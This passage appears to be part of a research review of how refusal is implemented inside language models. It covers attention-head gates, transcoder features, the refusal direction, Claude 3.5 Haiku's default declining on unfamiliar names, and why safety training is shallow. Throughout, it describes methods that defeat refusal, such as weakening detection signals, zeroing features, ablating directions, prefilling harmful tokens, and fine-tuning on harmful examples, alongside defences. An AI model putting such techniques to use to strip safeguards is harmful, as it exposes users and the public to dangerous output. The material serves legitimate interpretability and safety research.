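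Interchange identified candidate gates in 12 models from six developers, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models seem to spread gating over more heads. Removing the most important head had 58 times less effect in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 than in the 7-billion version, while the effect of swapping the top head's activation fell only from 2.4% to 1.3%. Removing one head at a time could therefore miss the mechanism in the largest models.

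Frank could also control how the models responded by changing the detection signal. Qwen3-8B initially refused all eight prompts about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. As Frank weakened the signal, the model began to evade the questions and finally gave factual answers. In Phi-4-mini, the same change turned refusals of dangerous requests into harmful guidance. Safety training must have left the ability to give this guidance in place and only restricted access to it, because a model can't provide guidance it never learned. This fits the view that models answer by default and that refusal is an exception triggered by the detection signal.

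However, the most detailed evidence concerns political censorship rather than safety. Qwen3-8B refused only 8% of the full set of 120 political prompts, and Tiananmen was the only category it consistently refused. Frank tested Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B on safety prompts and found a similar gate, but examined those models less closely.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives evidence that knowledge and refusal are separate in OLMo-3 7B, a model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and survived post-training with one rotation. Its refusal direction was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the closest equivalent in the base model. Removing that direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero but lowered the model's score on moral judgments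 only from 0.75 to 0.73. The low initial refusal rate makes this a weaker test than it would be in a model that refused nearly all harmful requests.

### Losing one feature and restoring one feature

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, found many cases where disabling a single feature stopped a model from refusing, although a partly redundant mechanism should survive the loss of one part. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but describe what an MLP layer computes as a sum of features. In each of five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, they selected 50 features that were more active on refused prompts than on harmless ones. They then held each feature at zero on prompts where it was normally active. Zeroing the most important feature turned 82.5% of refusals into harmful answers in Gemma 3 4B and 53.8% in Qwen3-8B.

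In Gemma 2 2B, Swain and Dutta also tried the reverse. They rewrote refused requests until the model answered them, which gave 182 pairs of original and rewritten prompts for ten features. On each rewritten prompt, they held one feature at the level it had reached on the original. Refusal returned in only 27 of the 182, or 14.8%. They conclude that refusal works like a conjunction, in which several features have to be active together and losing any one can end it.

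Joint necessity explains the results of restoring features better than the alternative that each feature controls refusal on its own topic, so that removing it ends refusal there and nowhere else. The interpretations of the ten features give that alternative some support. Removing a feature specialized in confidential information ended 85% of refusals, while removing the broadest feature ended 49%, probably because other features covered the same topics. But if a specialized feature alone controlled refusal on its topic, restoring it should bring refusal back. Restoring the confidentiality feature did so in only 10% of cases, and restoring another specialized feature never did.

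This result may not generalize far, for two reasons. First, the experiments used the base Gemma 2 2B model, which refuses by deflecting or echoing the prompt, so its refusals are harder to identify. Second, rewriting a prompt changes much of the model's activity, so a restored feature may fail because later layers respond differently. Prakash and colleagues, using a different kind of feature, found backups in Gemma 2 2B. They looked for one set that worked across all their prompts, while Swain and Dutta tested each feature only where it was active. A model could have many backups overall and still depend on a single feature for a particular request.

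### Transplanting weights

*Localizing Safety Alignment* uses weight transplantation, which copies parts of a model that refuses into one that doesn't, rather than removing parts from the first. In its largest test, the researchers copied weights from RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained model, into the model it was made from. They used 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe-R1-7B refused and the original model answered.

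| Weights transplanted | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| Best six of seven MLP blocks | 64 | 23 |

The MLP weights clearly transfer more refusal than the attention weights do. But transplanting each set separately produced refusals on at most 69 prompts in total, while the safety-trained model refused all 100. Refusing at least 31 of the prompts therefore required both sets of weights, or the few weights that belong to neither. Transplanting the MLP weights also caused a good deal of over-refusal, which suggests that they alone don't contain everything the safety-trained model uses to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

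The evidence is weaker for layers 8 to 11 than for MLP weights. That block restored more refusals than any other single block, but only 13, and the next best restored 11. Transplanting the first half of the network, which contains layers 8 to 11, restored 24 refusals, while transplanting the second half restored 44. Adding the seventh block to the best six reduced refusals from 64 to 61, so blocks can interfere with one another.

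This seems to conflict with the finding that post-training mainly changed attention weights in Qwen2.5-7B. The models and training methods differ, but the threshold may matter just as much. Thousands of MLP changes, each too small to pass the threshold, could together have a large effect. A transplant would include all of them, but a list of the largest changes would omit them.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, compared the circuits behind refusals of crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. For each category in Llama 3.1 8B, they selected the 20% of MLP output channels that most affected the difference between refusal-like and compliance-like text. The average Jaccard overlap between two categories was 0.571, which means that about 73% of the channels selected for one category were also selected for another,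 on average, compared with 20% for random selections. Most refusals therefore seem to use much the same channels, with some specialization by topic.

The selected channels were mostly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, not in the middle layers that the transplants pointed to. The selection method may explain the channels in the final layer. It compared the same harmful prompt followed by a typical refusal opening and by a typical compliant one, so channels that handle wording would score highly.

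Kasliwal and colleagues then trained only the selected channels to refuse more often, and compared the result with training only the lowest-ranked ones. Training the selected channels produced about 20 percentage points more refusal of harmful prompts on average. But training the lowest-ranked channels also raised refusal of sexual content, from 8.4% to 46.2%. Parts of a model that contribute little to refusal can evidently be trained to contribute more, so identifying the parts that produce refusal now doesn't show which parts could be trained to produce it.

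### The same model at two scales

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, also studied Qwen3-4B, but treated whole attention and MLP layers as the components. They removed the refusal direction from the output of selected components and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge whether the responses were harmful. Removing it from 11 of the 39 components that come before the point where the direction works best produced 90.9% of the full attack's effect. The 11 lie between layers 6 and 18, well before most of the 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues found. The neurons therefore seem to express a decision that the model has largely made by then, which would explain why removing them changes the wording much more than the outcome.

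Siu and colleagues take their result as evidence that refusal isn't diffuse. The mechanism involves 11 of 39 layers, which is fairly concentrated. But seven of those 11 are MLP layers, with about 68,000 neurons in total, so a researcher counting neurons could call the same mechanism widely spread.

Siu and colleagues also removed the direction from only the other 28 components. The attack success rate was 34.6% in Qwen3-4B, compared with 1.6% in the equivalent test on Gemma 2 2B. Both groups of components in Qwen seem to contribute to a total that has to be high enough for the model to refuse, as in the additive circuits of GPT-2 small. Siu and colleagues interpret the result as redundancy, but if the 11 components were a sufficient backup for the 28, refusal would have survived.

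Even when researchers study neurons, the result depends on which ones they select. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that one neuron can be enough to defeat refusal, in tests on seven models including Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues chose the 50 neurons from perturbation probing for their effect on the first word, so their result doesn't rule out another small set that controls the decision.

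Whether refusal in Qwen3-4B is localized depends on which components are examined and how refusal is measured. The standard refusal wording depends on a few dozen neurons in late layers, while the avoidance of harmful content depends on signals from many earlier layers that share a direction. Removing the 50 neurons eliminates most refusal phrases, but the model still avoids harmful content almost as often as before, so someone counting only those phrases would wrongly conclude that it had lost most of its safety.

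## Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default unless it recognizes the subject

In the models described so far, refusal mostly looks like something added to a model that would otherwise answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, instead declines by default when a user asks about a person or thing. Some of its internal features push it toward saying it can't answer, and it answers only if features for familiar subjects suppress them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this circuit in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The circuit is the clearest known case of a cautious default, although it guards against made-up facts rather than harmful requests.

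The researchers built a transcoder with 30 million features, spanning all the layers, as a substitute for the model's MLP layers. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features raised or lowered others on the way to the first word of the reply. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by raising or suppressing the same features in Claude. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Their results are therefore good evidence that the circuit exists, but not good evidence of how often the model relies on it.

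### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when the prompt had no chat formatting. That is a reasonable guess for a network trained to continue text, since the name of a sport usually comes next. But when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it couldn't find a definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

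Two pathways compete to produce the first word of this reply. Features related to sports push the model toward naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it toward an apology. For Batkin, the push toward an apology is stronger. The "can't answer" features are also active when the assistant corrects a user's premise or admits that it has too little information. Features that are active on almost any exchange between a user and the assistant activate them directly, and so do features for unfamiliar names, which seem to come on whenever a name appears.

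When asked the same question about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activate more general features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. Because the "can't answer" features are then weak or inactive, they don't outweigh the push toward naming a sport.

Declining is the default because the features for ordinary chat directly activate the "can't answer" features. The model therefore leans toward declining before it has any evidence about the name, and recognition acts like the permission signal in toy design B. If only unfamiliar names activated the "can't answer" features, the circuit would be another gated exception, with an unfamiliarity detector in place of a danger detector.

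To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ordinary chat adds 2 to the "can't answer" signal, an unfamiliar name adds u, and recognition subtracts k, with the total never falling below 0. The model declines if the total exceeds 1.5, the strength of the push toward an answer.

| Case | u | k | "Can't answer" signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 1 | 0 | 3 | Declines |
| Jordan | 0 | 4 | 0 | Answers |
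| Jordan, with recognition removed | 0 | 0 | 2 | Declines |
| Jordan, with an unfamiliar-name signal added | 1 | 4 | 0 | Answers |
| A familiar name, but an unknown fact | 0 | 1 | 1 | Invents an answer |

### What happened when the researchers intervened

When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer and known-entity features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Design B predicts this result when someone forces the permission signal up. The opposite test, suppressing the known-answer features on the question about Jordan, gave a weaker result. The model sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty but are not refusals. The researchers had asked for a one-word answer, which may explain the odd form.

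To the researchers' surprise, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the question about Jordan wasn't enough to make the model decline. One possible explanation, based on the fourth row of the table, is that strong recognition cancelled the extra input. Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious and think they have found only part of the mechanism, because they had to change features by large amounts, compared with their normal activity, to get interesting effects.

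The pickleball answer also shows that the model declines by default only in conversation. Without chat formatting, the same network guesses. Fine-tuning gave it a tendency to decline in conversation, which operates through features that respond to conversation. Declining is therefore a kind of exception to an older default of guessing, and it applies when the model detects that it is acting as an assistant. Anything that weakened this detection could bring back the guessing, even if the recognition features stayed the same.

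### Recognition without knowledge

Claude 3.5 Haiku can recognize a name but lack the information to answer a question about it. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in Karpathy's field that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's coauthors, the model responded that it had no reliable information.

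In the graphs, the known-answer and known-entity features were inactive for Batson, but several were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan. This weak activity was apparently enough to turn off the default, and the model then produced the most plausible title it could. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the "can't answer" features grew more active and the model eventually declined to name a paper. When they activated the same features for Batson, the model invented a paper, and the effect grew with the strength of the activation.

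Design B permits this failure. A permission signal is useful only if it tracks what makes an answer acceptable, and familiarity with a person is a poor guide to whether the model can get a particular fact about them right. The errors are also hard to notice, because a model with knowledge of the field will produce a credible guess. A stricter threshold would prevent some of them but also make the model decline more questions it could have answered.

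### Recognition in Gemma before and after chat training

Fine-tuning probably didn't have to create recognition from nothing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features for it in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that responded to one group but not the other, and scored each feature by

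s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

with the two terms reversed for features of unknown entities. A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.8. To find general features, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four types of entity and kept the feature for which this was highest. The best ones were in the middle layers. One responded to Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "20 Angry Men".

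These features also affected the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, although the autoencoders had learned them from the base model. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost every time. Preventing every part of the network from writing to that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity direction lowered refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it would normally decline to discuss. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused a mechanism from pretraining. They found similar but weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

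The unknown-entity direction also changed how the model looked up facts. Some attention heads in later layers normally carry information from the entity's name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the direction reduced their attention even to known names. An unfamiliar name may therefore both encourage the model to decline and interfere with its recall.

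Ferrando and colleagues had to add steering vectors about twice the normal size of the residual stream to change how often the model declined. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether the unknown-entity feature matters at the levels it reaches by itself. When they repeated the strong steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, the share that Gemma 2 2B declined rose from 33% to 79%. But when they set the feature to a high value within its natural range at the last token of the name, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. In a similar test, an ordinary refusal direction set to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points. So the single feature can control whether Gemma declines, but the model probably doesn't rely on it much.

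Che and Li also swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown entities, both for the published features and for difference-in-means directions they computed themselves. For each swap, the table shows how much of the natural difference in declining was reproduced or removed.

| What they swapped | "Unknown" value placed in a question about a known entity | "Known" value placed in a question about an unknown entity |
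|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

The effects of the two features are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the two directions differ. In Llama, one "unknown" signal was nearly enough to make the model decline, while a false "known" signal hardly ever made it answer. This is what we would expect if the signals were redundant and any one of them could maintain the refusal. In Gemma, a false "known" signal removed most of the difference, as if the model needed several signals together to decline. A false "known" signal would therefore weaken refusal much more in Gemma than in Llama, at least at the one layer and token that Che and Li tested.

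Gemma 2 2B also shows that good recognition doesn't produce a cautious default by itself. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked it about invented places and people, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onward, a simple classifier could perfectly separate invented entities from real ones using the model's activations, yet the model made up answers to roughly 70% of the questions about invented ones. Adding one direction that perfectly separated the two groups made the model fabricate answers more often.

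The direction that best detected invented entities was almost perpendicular to the one that produced refusals, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 both before and after chat training. Galeone and colleagues warn that this angle doesn't predict which behaviors can be steered. The 70% figure is more informative, because it shows that training can leave an accurate detector only loosely connected to the decision to decline.

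### Ten open models and the opposite order

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found something closer to design A in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference just before its first word:

Δ = (highest logit among words that begin an answer) − (highest logit among words that begin an abstention)

A positive Δ predicts an answer, and its sign matched the full response in 97.6% of cases. On questions with no supportable answer, Δ was positive 27% of the time on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

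The researchers then identified the attention heads and MLP layers that mattered most to Δ, a median of 5.2% of each model's components. The preference for answering generally built up until about 80% of the way through the network. Components that promote abstaining acted mostly after that and were often too weak to reverse the preference. Moderately amplifying those components reduced the rate of unsupported answers from about 30% to 20%, but raised the rate at which the models declined answerable questions from 32% to about 42%.

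Removing the components that promote answers turned 31.7% of abstentions into answers and only 3.4% of answers into abstentions. This complicates the picture of a push to answer and a late correction, under which removing those components should have made the models decline more. Nguyen and colleagues think the components also help the models distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so removing them weakens both that ability and the push to answer.

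The contrast with Claude 3.5 Haiku is smaller than it looks, because Claude's sports features also push toward an answer, and a component that acts late could still be active by default. To settle this, an experimenter would have to check whether the abstaining components are active on questions that give no reason to abstain. The questions also differ, since Nguyen and colleagues used questions without a definite answer and passages that lacked the necessary facts. Recognizing the subject helps little with these and could even hurt. For example, a question about what Michael Jordan ate on some day in 1987 would presumably activate Claude's known-entity features just as a question about basketball does.

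### How often current models guess

No comparable circuit study exists for the strongest models of late 2026, but their behavior is easy to measure. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks each one 3,000 factual questions. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the company counts how often it guessed instead of declining. The figures below come from the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and September 2026 article on GPT-6 Astra.

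| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These are shares of the questions a model misses, not of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. A model that accurate would answer about 10% of all questions wrong if it guessed on half of those it didn't know. A model that knew 40% of the answers and guessed on a fifth of the rest would get slightly more wrong, at 12%.

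Guessing rates, like over-refusal rates, don't reveal a model's default, so they can't establish that Gemini 4 declines by default or that GPT-6.2 answers by default. A model that answers by default would rarely guess if it had a sensitive detector for its own ignorance, and a model that declines by default, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, would guess often if a faintly familiar name were enough to make it answer. Similarly, the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra could have come from a new circuit or from a new threshold in the old one. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention, such as suppressing recognition on easy questions and checking whether the model starts to decline.

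### Could the same default prevent harmful answers?

Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to use its cautious default to refuse harmful requests. Lindsey and colleagues examined its refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model will write an advertisement for either product separately. It refuses the combination because of its knowledge of the gas, not because it lacks knowledge of the subject.

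The researchers traced connections back from the refusal and found features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, that are active mostly in ordinary text. These activate broader features for harmful requests, which are active mostly in conversations and trigger the refusal. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning connects them to a general signal. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential, and they formed loose groups rather than a single classifier. So the same model can decline by default when it might not know an answer, but refuse harmful requests only when features for harm trigger the refusal.

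The two kinds of refusal may still share mechanisms, which would make it easier to extend the default to harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* tested this with 213 matched sets of four prompts. In one template, a user asks how to find someone's phone number. The knowledge version names a person who doesn't exist, and the safety version names a real person whose number the model shouldn't give out. Each version has a similarly worded control that the model should answer. The researchers kept only sets on which all six models refused the knowledge and safety prompts and answered both controls. The models were chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a variant of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal.

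For each kind of refusal, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from the refused prompts and their controls. The two directions were most alike at a layer usually a quarter to halfway through the network, where their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. Despite this similarity, classifiers trained on one kind of refusal didn't transfer equally well to the other.

| Classifier | Accuracy on knowledge prompts | Accuracy on safety prompts |
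|---|---|---|
| Trained on knowledge prompts | 95–96% | 58–63% |
| Trained on safety prompts | 80–86% | 82–86% |

The classifier for missing knowledge carried over poorly to harmful requests, compared with the 50% that guessing would score, while the safety classifier worked about equally well on both kinds of request. The researchers say the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. The direction shared by both kinds of refusal favors words such as "sorry". The two kinds separate sharply only in the last layers, where refusals for missing knowledge favor words about uncertainty or availability and safety refusals favor words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

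The choice of prompts may explain part of the asymmetry. A request for a fictional person's phone number still resembles a request for private information, so a safety classifier could recognize it for that reason alone. But the asymmetry persisted in two newer models, in variants trained in the reverse order, and on a second set of matched prompts from another source, so the original wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

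These results suggest that a safety default could reuse the part of the model that produces a refusal, but not the recognition signal that allows an answer. Recognition would be a poor test of whether answering is safe, because a model can give the most dangerous help on subjects it knows well. Training would have to teach the model a different signal that tracks whether a request is acceptable, and make the model refuse when that signal is absent. Nobody has reported such a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

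Even a successful safety default would have weaknesses. If both kinds of refusal depend on the shared direction, one intervention against it could make the model both invent facts and give harmful answers. This is untested, because the researchers added directions but didn't remove them. A safety default could also fail the way the existing default did for Karpathy, if a harmful request looked enough like a familiar harmless one to activate the permission signal.

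## How repeated refusal wording concentrates refusal in OLMo 2

Safety training usually installs an exception rather than a cautious default, which may be partly due to how refusals begin. A model can satisfy most of its safety training by changing the first few words of its reply, and those words hardly vary in most training data. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training had mainly changed those first words in Llama 2 and Gemma. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) connected repeated openings to the single refusal direction, using OLMo 2 1B, a small open model.

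### The first few tokens

On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues also tested the base models, which had no safety training. Base Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and base Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Both models had evidently learned to complete a refusal during pretraining, so safety training only had to make them start one.

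The opening has this effect whether or not the request is harmful. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues started the replies of base Olmo-3-7B with "I'm sorry", the model refused harmful and harmless requests alike (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, 2026). The model therefore has to make any judgment about harm when it chooses the opening.

To find where safety training had changed the chat models, Qi and colleagues compared each with its base version along a set of prewritten harmful answers. At each position, both models had read the same request and the same part of the answer, and each assigned a probability to every possible next token. The researchers measured the difference with KL divergence:

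D = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Here p is the chat model's probability for token x, q is the base model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. D is 0 when the two models give every token the same probability. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9, the base model gives it 0.1, and both give the rest to the same other token, D is about 1.76. In both model families, D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions for the next tokens were close to the base model's.

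The models' behavior was mostly consistent with this. When Qi and colleagues started Llama 2's reply with five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%. Only replies with the highest harmfulness score counted as successes, and many scored lower, so safety training may have had some effect beyond the opening.

The model can still detect harm partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn and inserted them again partway through harmful answers. It reports that activations at these tokens revealed the harm more clearly as the answer grew longer, while activations at the answer's own tokens revealed much less. Arditi and colleagues extracted the refusal direction from the same kind of template tokens. Although detection continues through the reply, the model mostly decides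 whether to refuse once, at the start. Refusal is therefore localized in the reply, though not necessarily in the network.

### Refusing partway through a reply

Qi and colleagues tried to extend refusal beyond the opening of an answer by training Llama 2 7B Chat on recovery examples built from 256 harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came at the start as usual, and half the time it came abruptly after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The researchers also mixed in ordinary requests, paired with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its other behavior the same.

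| Test | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Reply begins with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begins with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Request includes text optimized to defeat refusal | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Researchers vary the settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The results in the first two rows are the least surprising, because 5 and 40 tokens are both within the range the training covered. The improvement against the other two attacks is better evidence that the training generalized. The model learned to trigger the exception at many points in a reply instead of one, but the training didn't make refusal the default.

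Concentrating refusal in the opening also makes it easy to undo. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its first few tokens changed most, and six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. They therefore designed a training objective that resists changes to the opening. It multiplies the usual gradient at position t by

w = 2σ(βΔ)

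where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and Δ is the log probability of the training token under the original model minus its log probability under the fine-tuned one. The constant β controls how strongly the objective resists change at that position. The researchers set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose fine-tuning has already made a token ten times as likely as it was. If it is the third token, its gradient drops to about 2% of the usual size, but if it is the thirtieth, its gradient stays at 89%.

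With this objective, the 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The objective also helped when the new data was harmless. Training Llama 2 to summarize conversations raised the rate to 23.4% with the ordinary objective and to 3.2% with the constrained one. The constrained objective slightly lowered the summary quality score, from 51.7 to 50.1. The drop was larger for school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

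This could protect a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, but not a model whose weights anyone can download, because whoever fine-tunes that model chooses the objective.

Of the two remedies for this weakness, recovery examples spread refusal over more of the reply, while the constrained objective protects it in the opening. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. It also keeps control near the start of the reply, but replaces the refusal phrase with an explicit decision about safety. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe depending on the new value, so the model still had a single point of control.

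### Why training concentrates on the opening

The mathematics of a single training step helps explain both why refusal depends on the first few tokens and why it follows one direction. Let h be the activation after the last layer, at the point where the reply begins. Each token k has an output vector w_k, and the model gives the token a higher probability the more h points along w_k. If the training example begins with token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is

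g = Σ p_k w_k − w_r

where p_k is the probability the model currently gives to token k. Labunets uses this gradient to study what refusal training does to activations. A training step tends to move h against g, toward the output vector of the desired token and away from the tokens the model expected.

Suppose that the only possible first tokens are "I" and "Sure", and that the training refusal begins with "I". The formula becomes

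g = (1 − p_I)(w_Sure − w_I)

The first factor determines the gradient's size. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.1, the factor is 0.9, but if the model gives it 0.9, the factor is 0.1. Tokens that the model already predicts well therefore contribute little to training.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to explain why safety training mostly changes the opening of a response. After "I cannot", a base model is already likely to continue with a refusal, so training on the later tokens changes it little. The paper proves that the gradient at late positions approaches zero as the probability of the next token approaches 1. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, though, this probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but leveled off at around 0.5. In the two-token example, a probability of 0.5 still leaves the gradient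 at half its maximum. The argument therefore explains why training changes the opening more than the later tokens, but not why it would leave the later tokens unchanged.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many parts of the loss. Qi and colleagues point to the training data instead. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own replies. If it always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for how it continues one.

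The same pattern appears outside safety training. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train base versions of Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems, and the largest changes were again in the first two tokens. Some newer safety training reaches further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, at positions 20 to 100, preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version. Common methods therefore tend to produce shallow changes, but training doesn't make this inevitable.

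### From one opening to one direction

The second factor in the two-token formula, w_Sure − w_I, determines the gradient's direction and doesn't depend on what the user asked. If every refusal begins with "I", requests about explosives and about tax fraud both push h toward w_I. Labunets proposes that this repeated push concentrates refusal in one direction across many topics.

Labunets measures the concentration with the stable rank. The singular values of a set of vectors measure how strongly the set extends along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It is 1 when all the vectors lie along one line and grows as they spread more evenly over several directions.

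For the first tokens of a set of refusals, the stable rank has a simple formula. Imagine a table with one row for each refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. Because no row has two 1s, the columns are perpendicular to one another, and the squared singular values are just the number of refusals that begin with each token. These numbers add up to N, the number of refusals, so

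stable rank = N / (count of the commonest first token) = 1 / (share of the commonest first token)

| First tokens of 100 refusals | Stable rank |
|---|---|
| All "I" | 1 |
| 80 "I", 20 others | 1.25 |
| 50 "I", 50 others that are all different | 2 |
| Ten openings, used ten times each | 10 |

The third row contains 51 different openings, but its stable rank is only 2 because one opening accounts for half the refusals. Stable rank depends on how often the most common opening appears, so adding a few rare alternatives changes it very little. Llama 2's own refusals would have a stable rank of at most 1.04, because "I cannot" and "I apologize" share their first token.

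Refusals with different wording can still begin with the same token. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) draws its training refusals from 20 templates to avoid overfitting to any one pattern, but many of the templates begin with "I". If 16 of the 20 did, and training used all 20 equally often, the stable rank would still be 1.25.

The formula describes the training targets, but the effect on activations could differ because the gradient also depends on the model's existing predictions, and each earlier layer transforms it. Labunets proves that an idealized layer can increase or decrease the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ measures how unevenly the layer stretches different directions. With κ = 2, that allows a factor of 4 for one layer and 65,536 for eight, so the bound is too loose to tell us much about a deep network.

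Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals that had between 1 and 16 different first tokens and computed the gradients without changing the model. The gradients generally had a higher stable rank when the refusals had more different first tokens. This increase persisted through backpropagation to earlier layers, and the stable rank was about 2.3 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, the last layer. Layer 7 is one of the layers where removing the refusal direction works best in this model.

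### What the OLMo 2 checkpoints show

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from several stages of OLMo 2's training. Labunets computed a difference-in-means direction in each one from 60 harmful prompts and tested how much removing it reduced refusal. The base model rarely refused, and removing its direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and removing the direction reduced refusal. The direction stayed much the same through preference training and reinforcement learning, up to the final model.

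This fits the idea that training on example refusals creates the direction. But removing the direction reduced refusal much more in the later checkpoints than just after supervised fine-tuning, even though the stable rank had barely changed. Something other than stable rank must have made the later models more dependent on the direction. Labunets cautions that the stages used different data and objectives, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the change.

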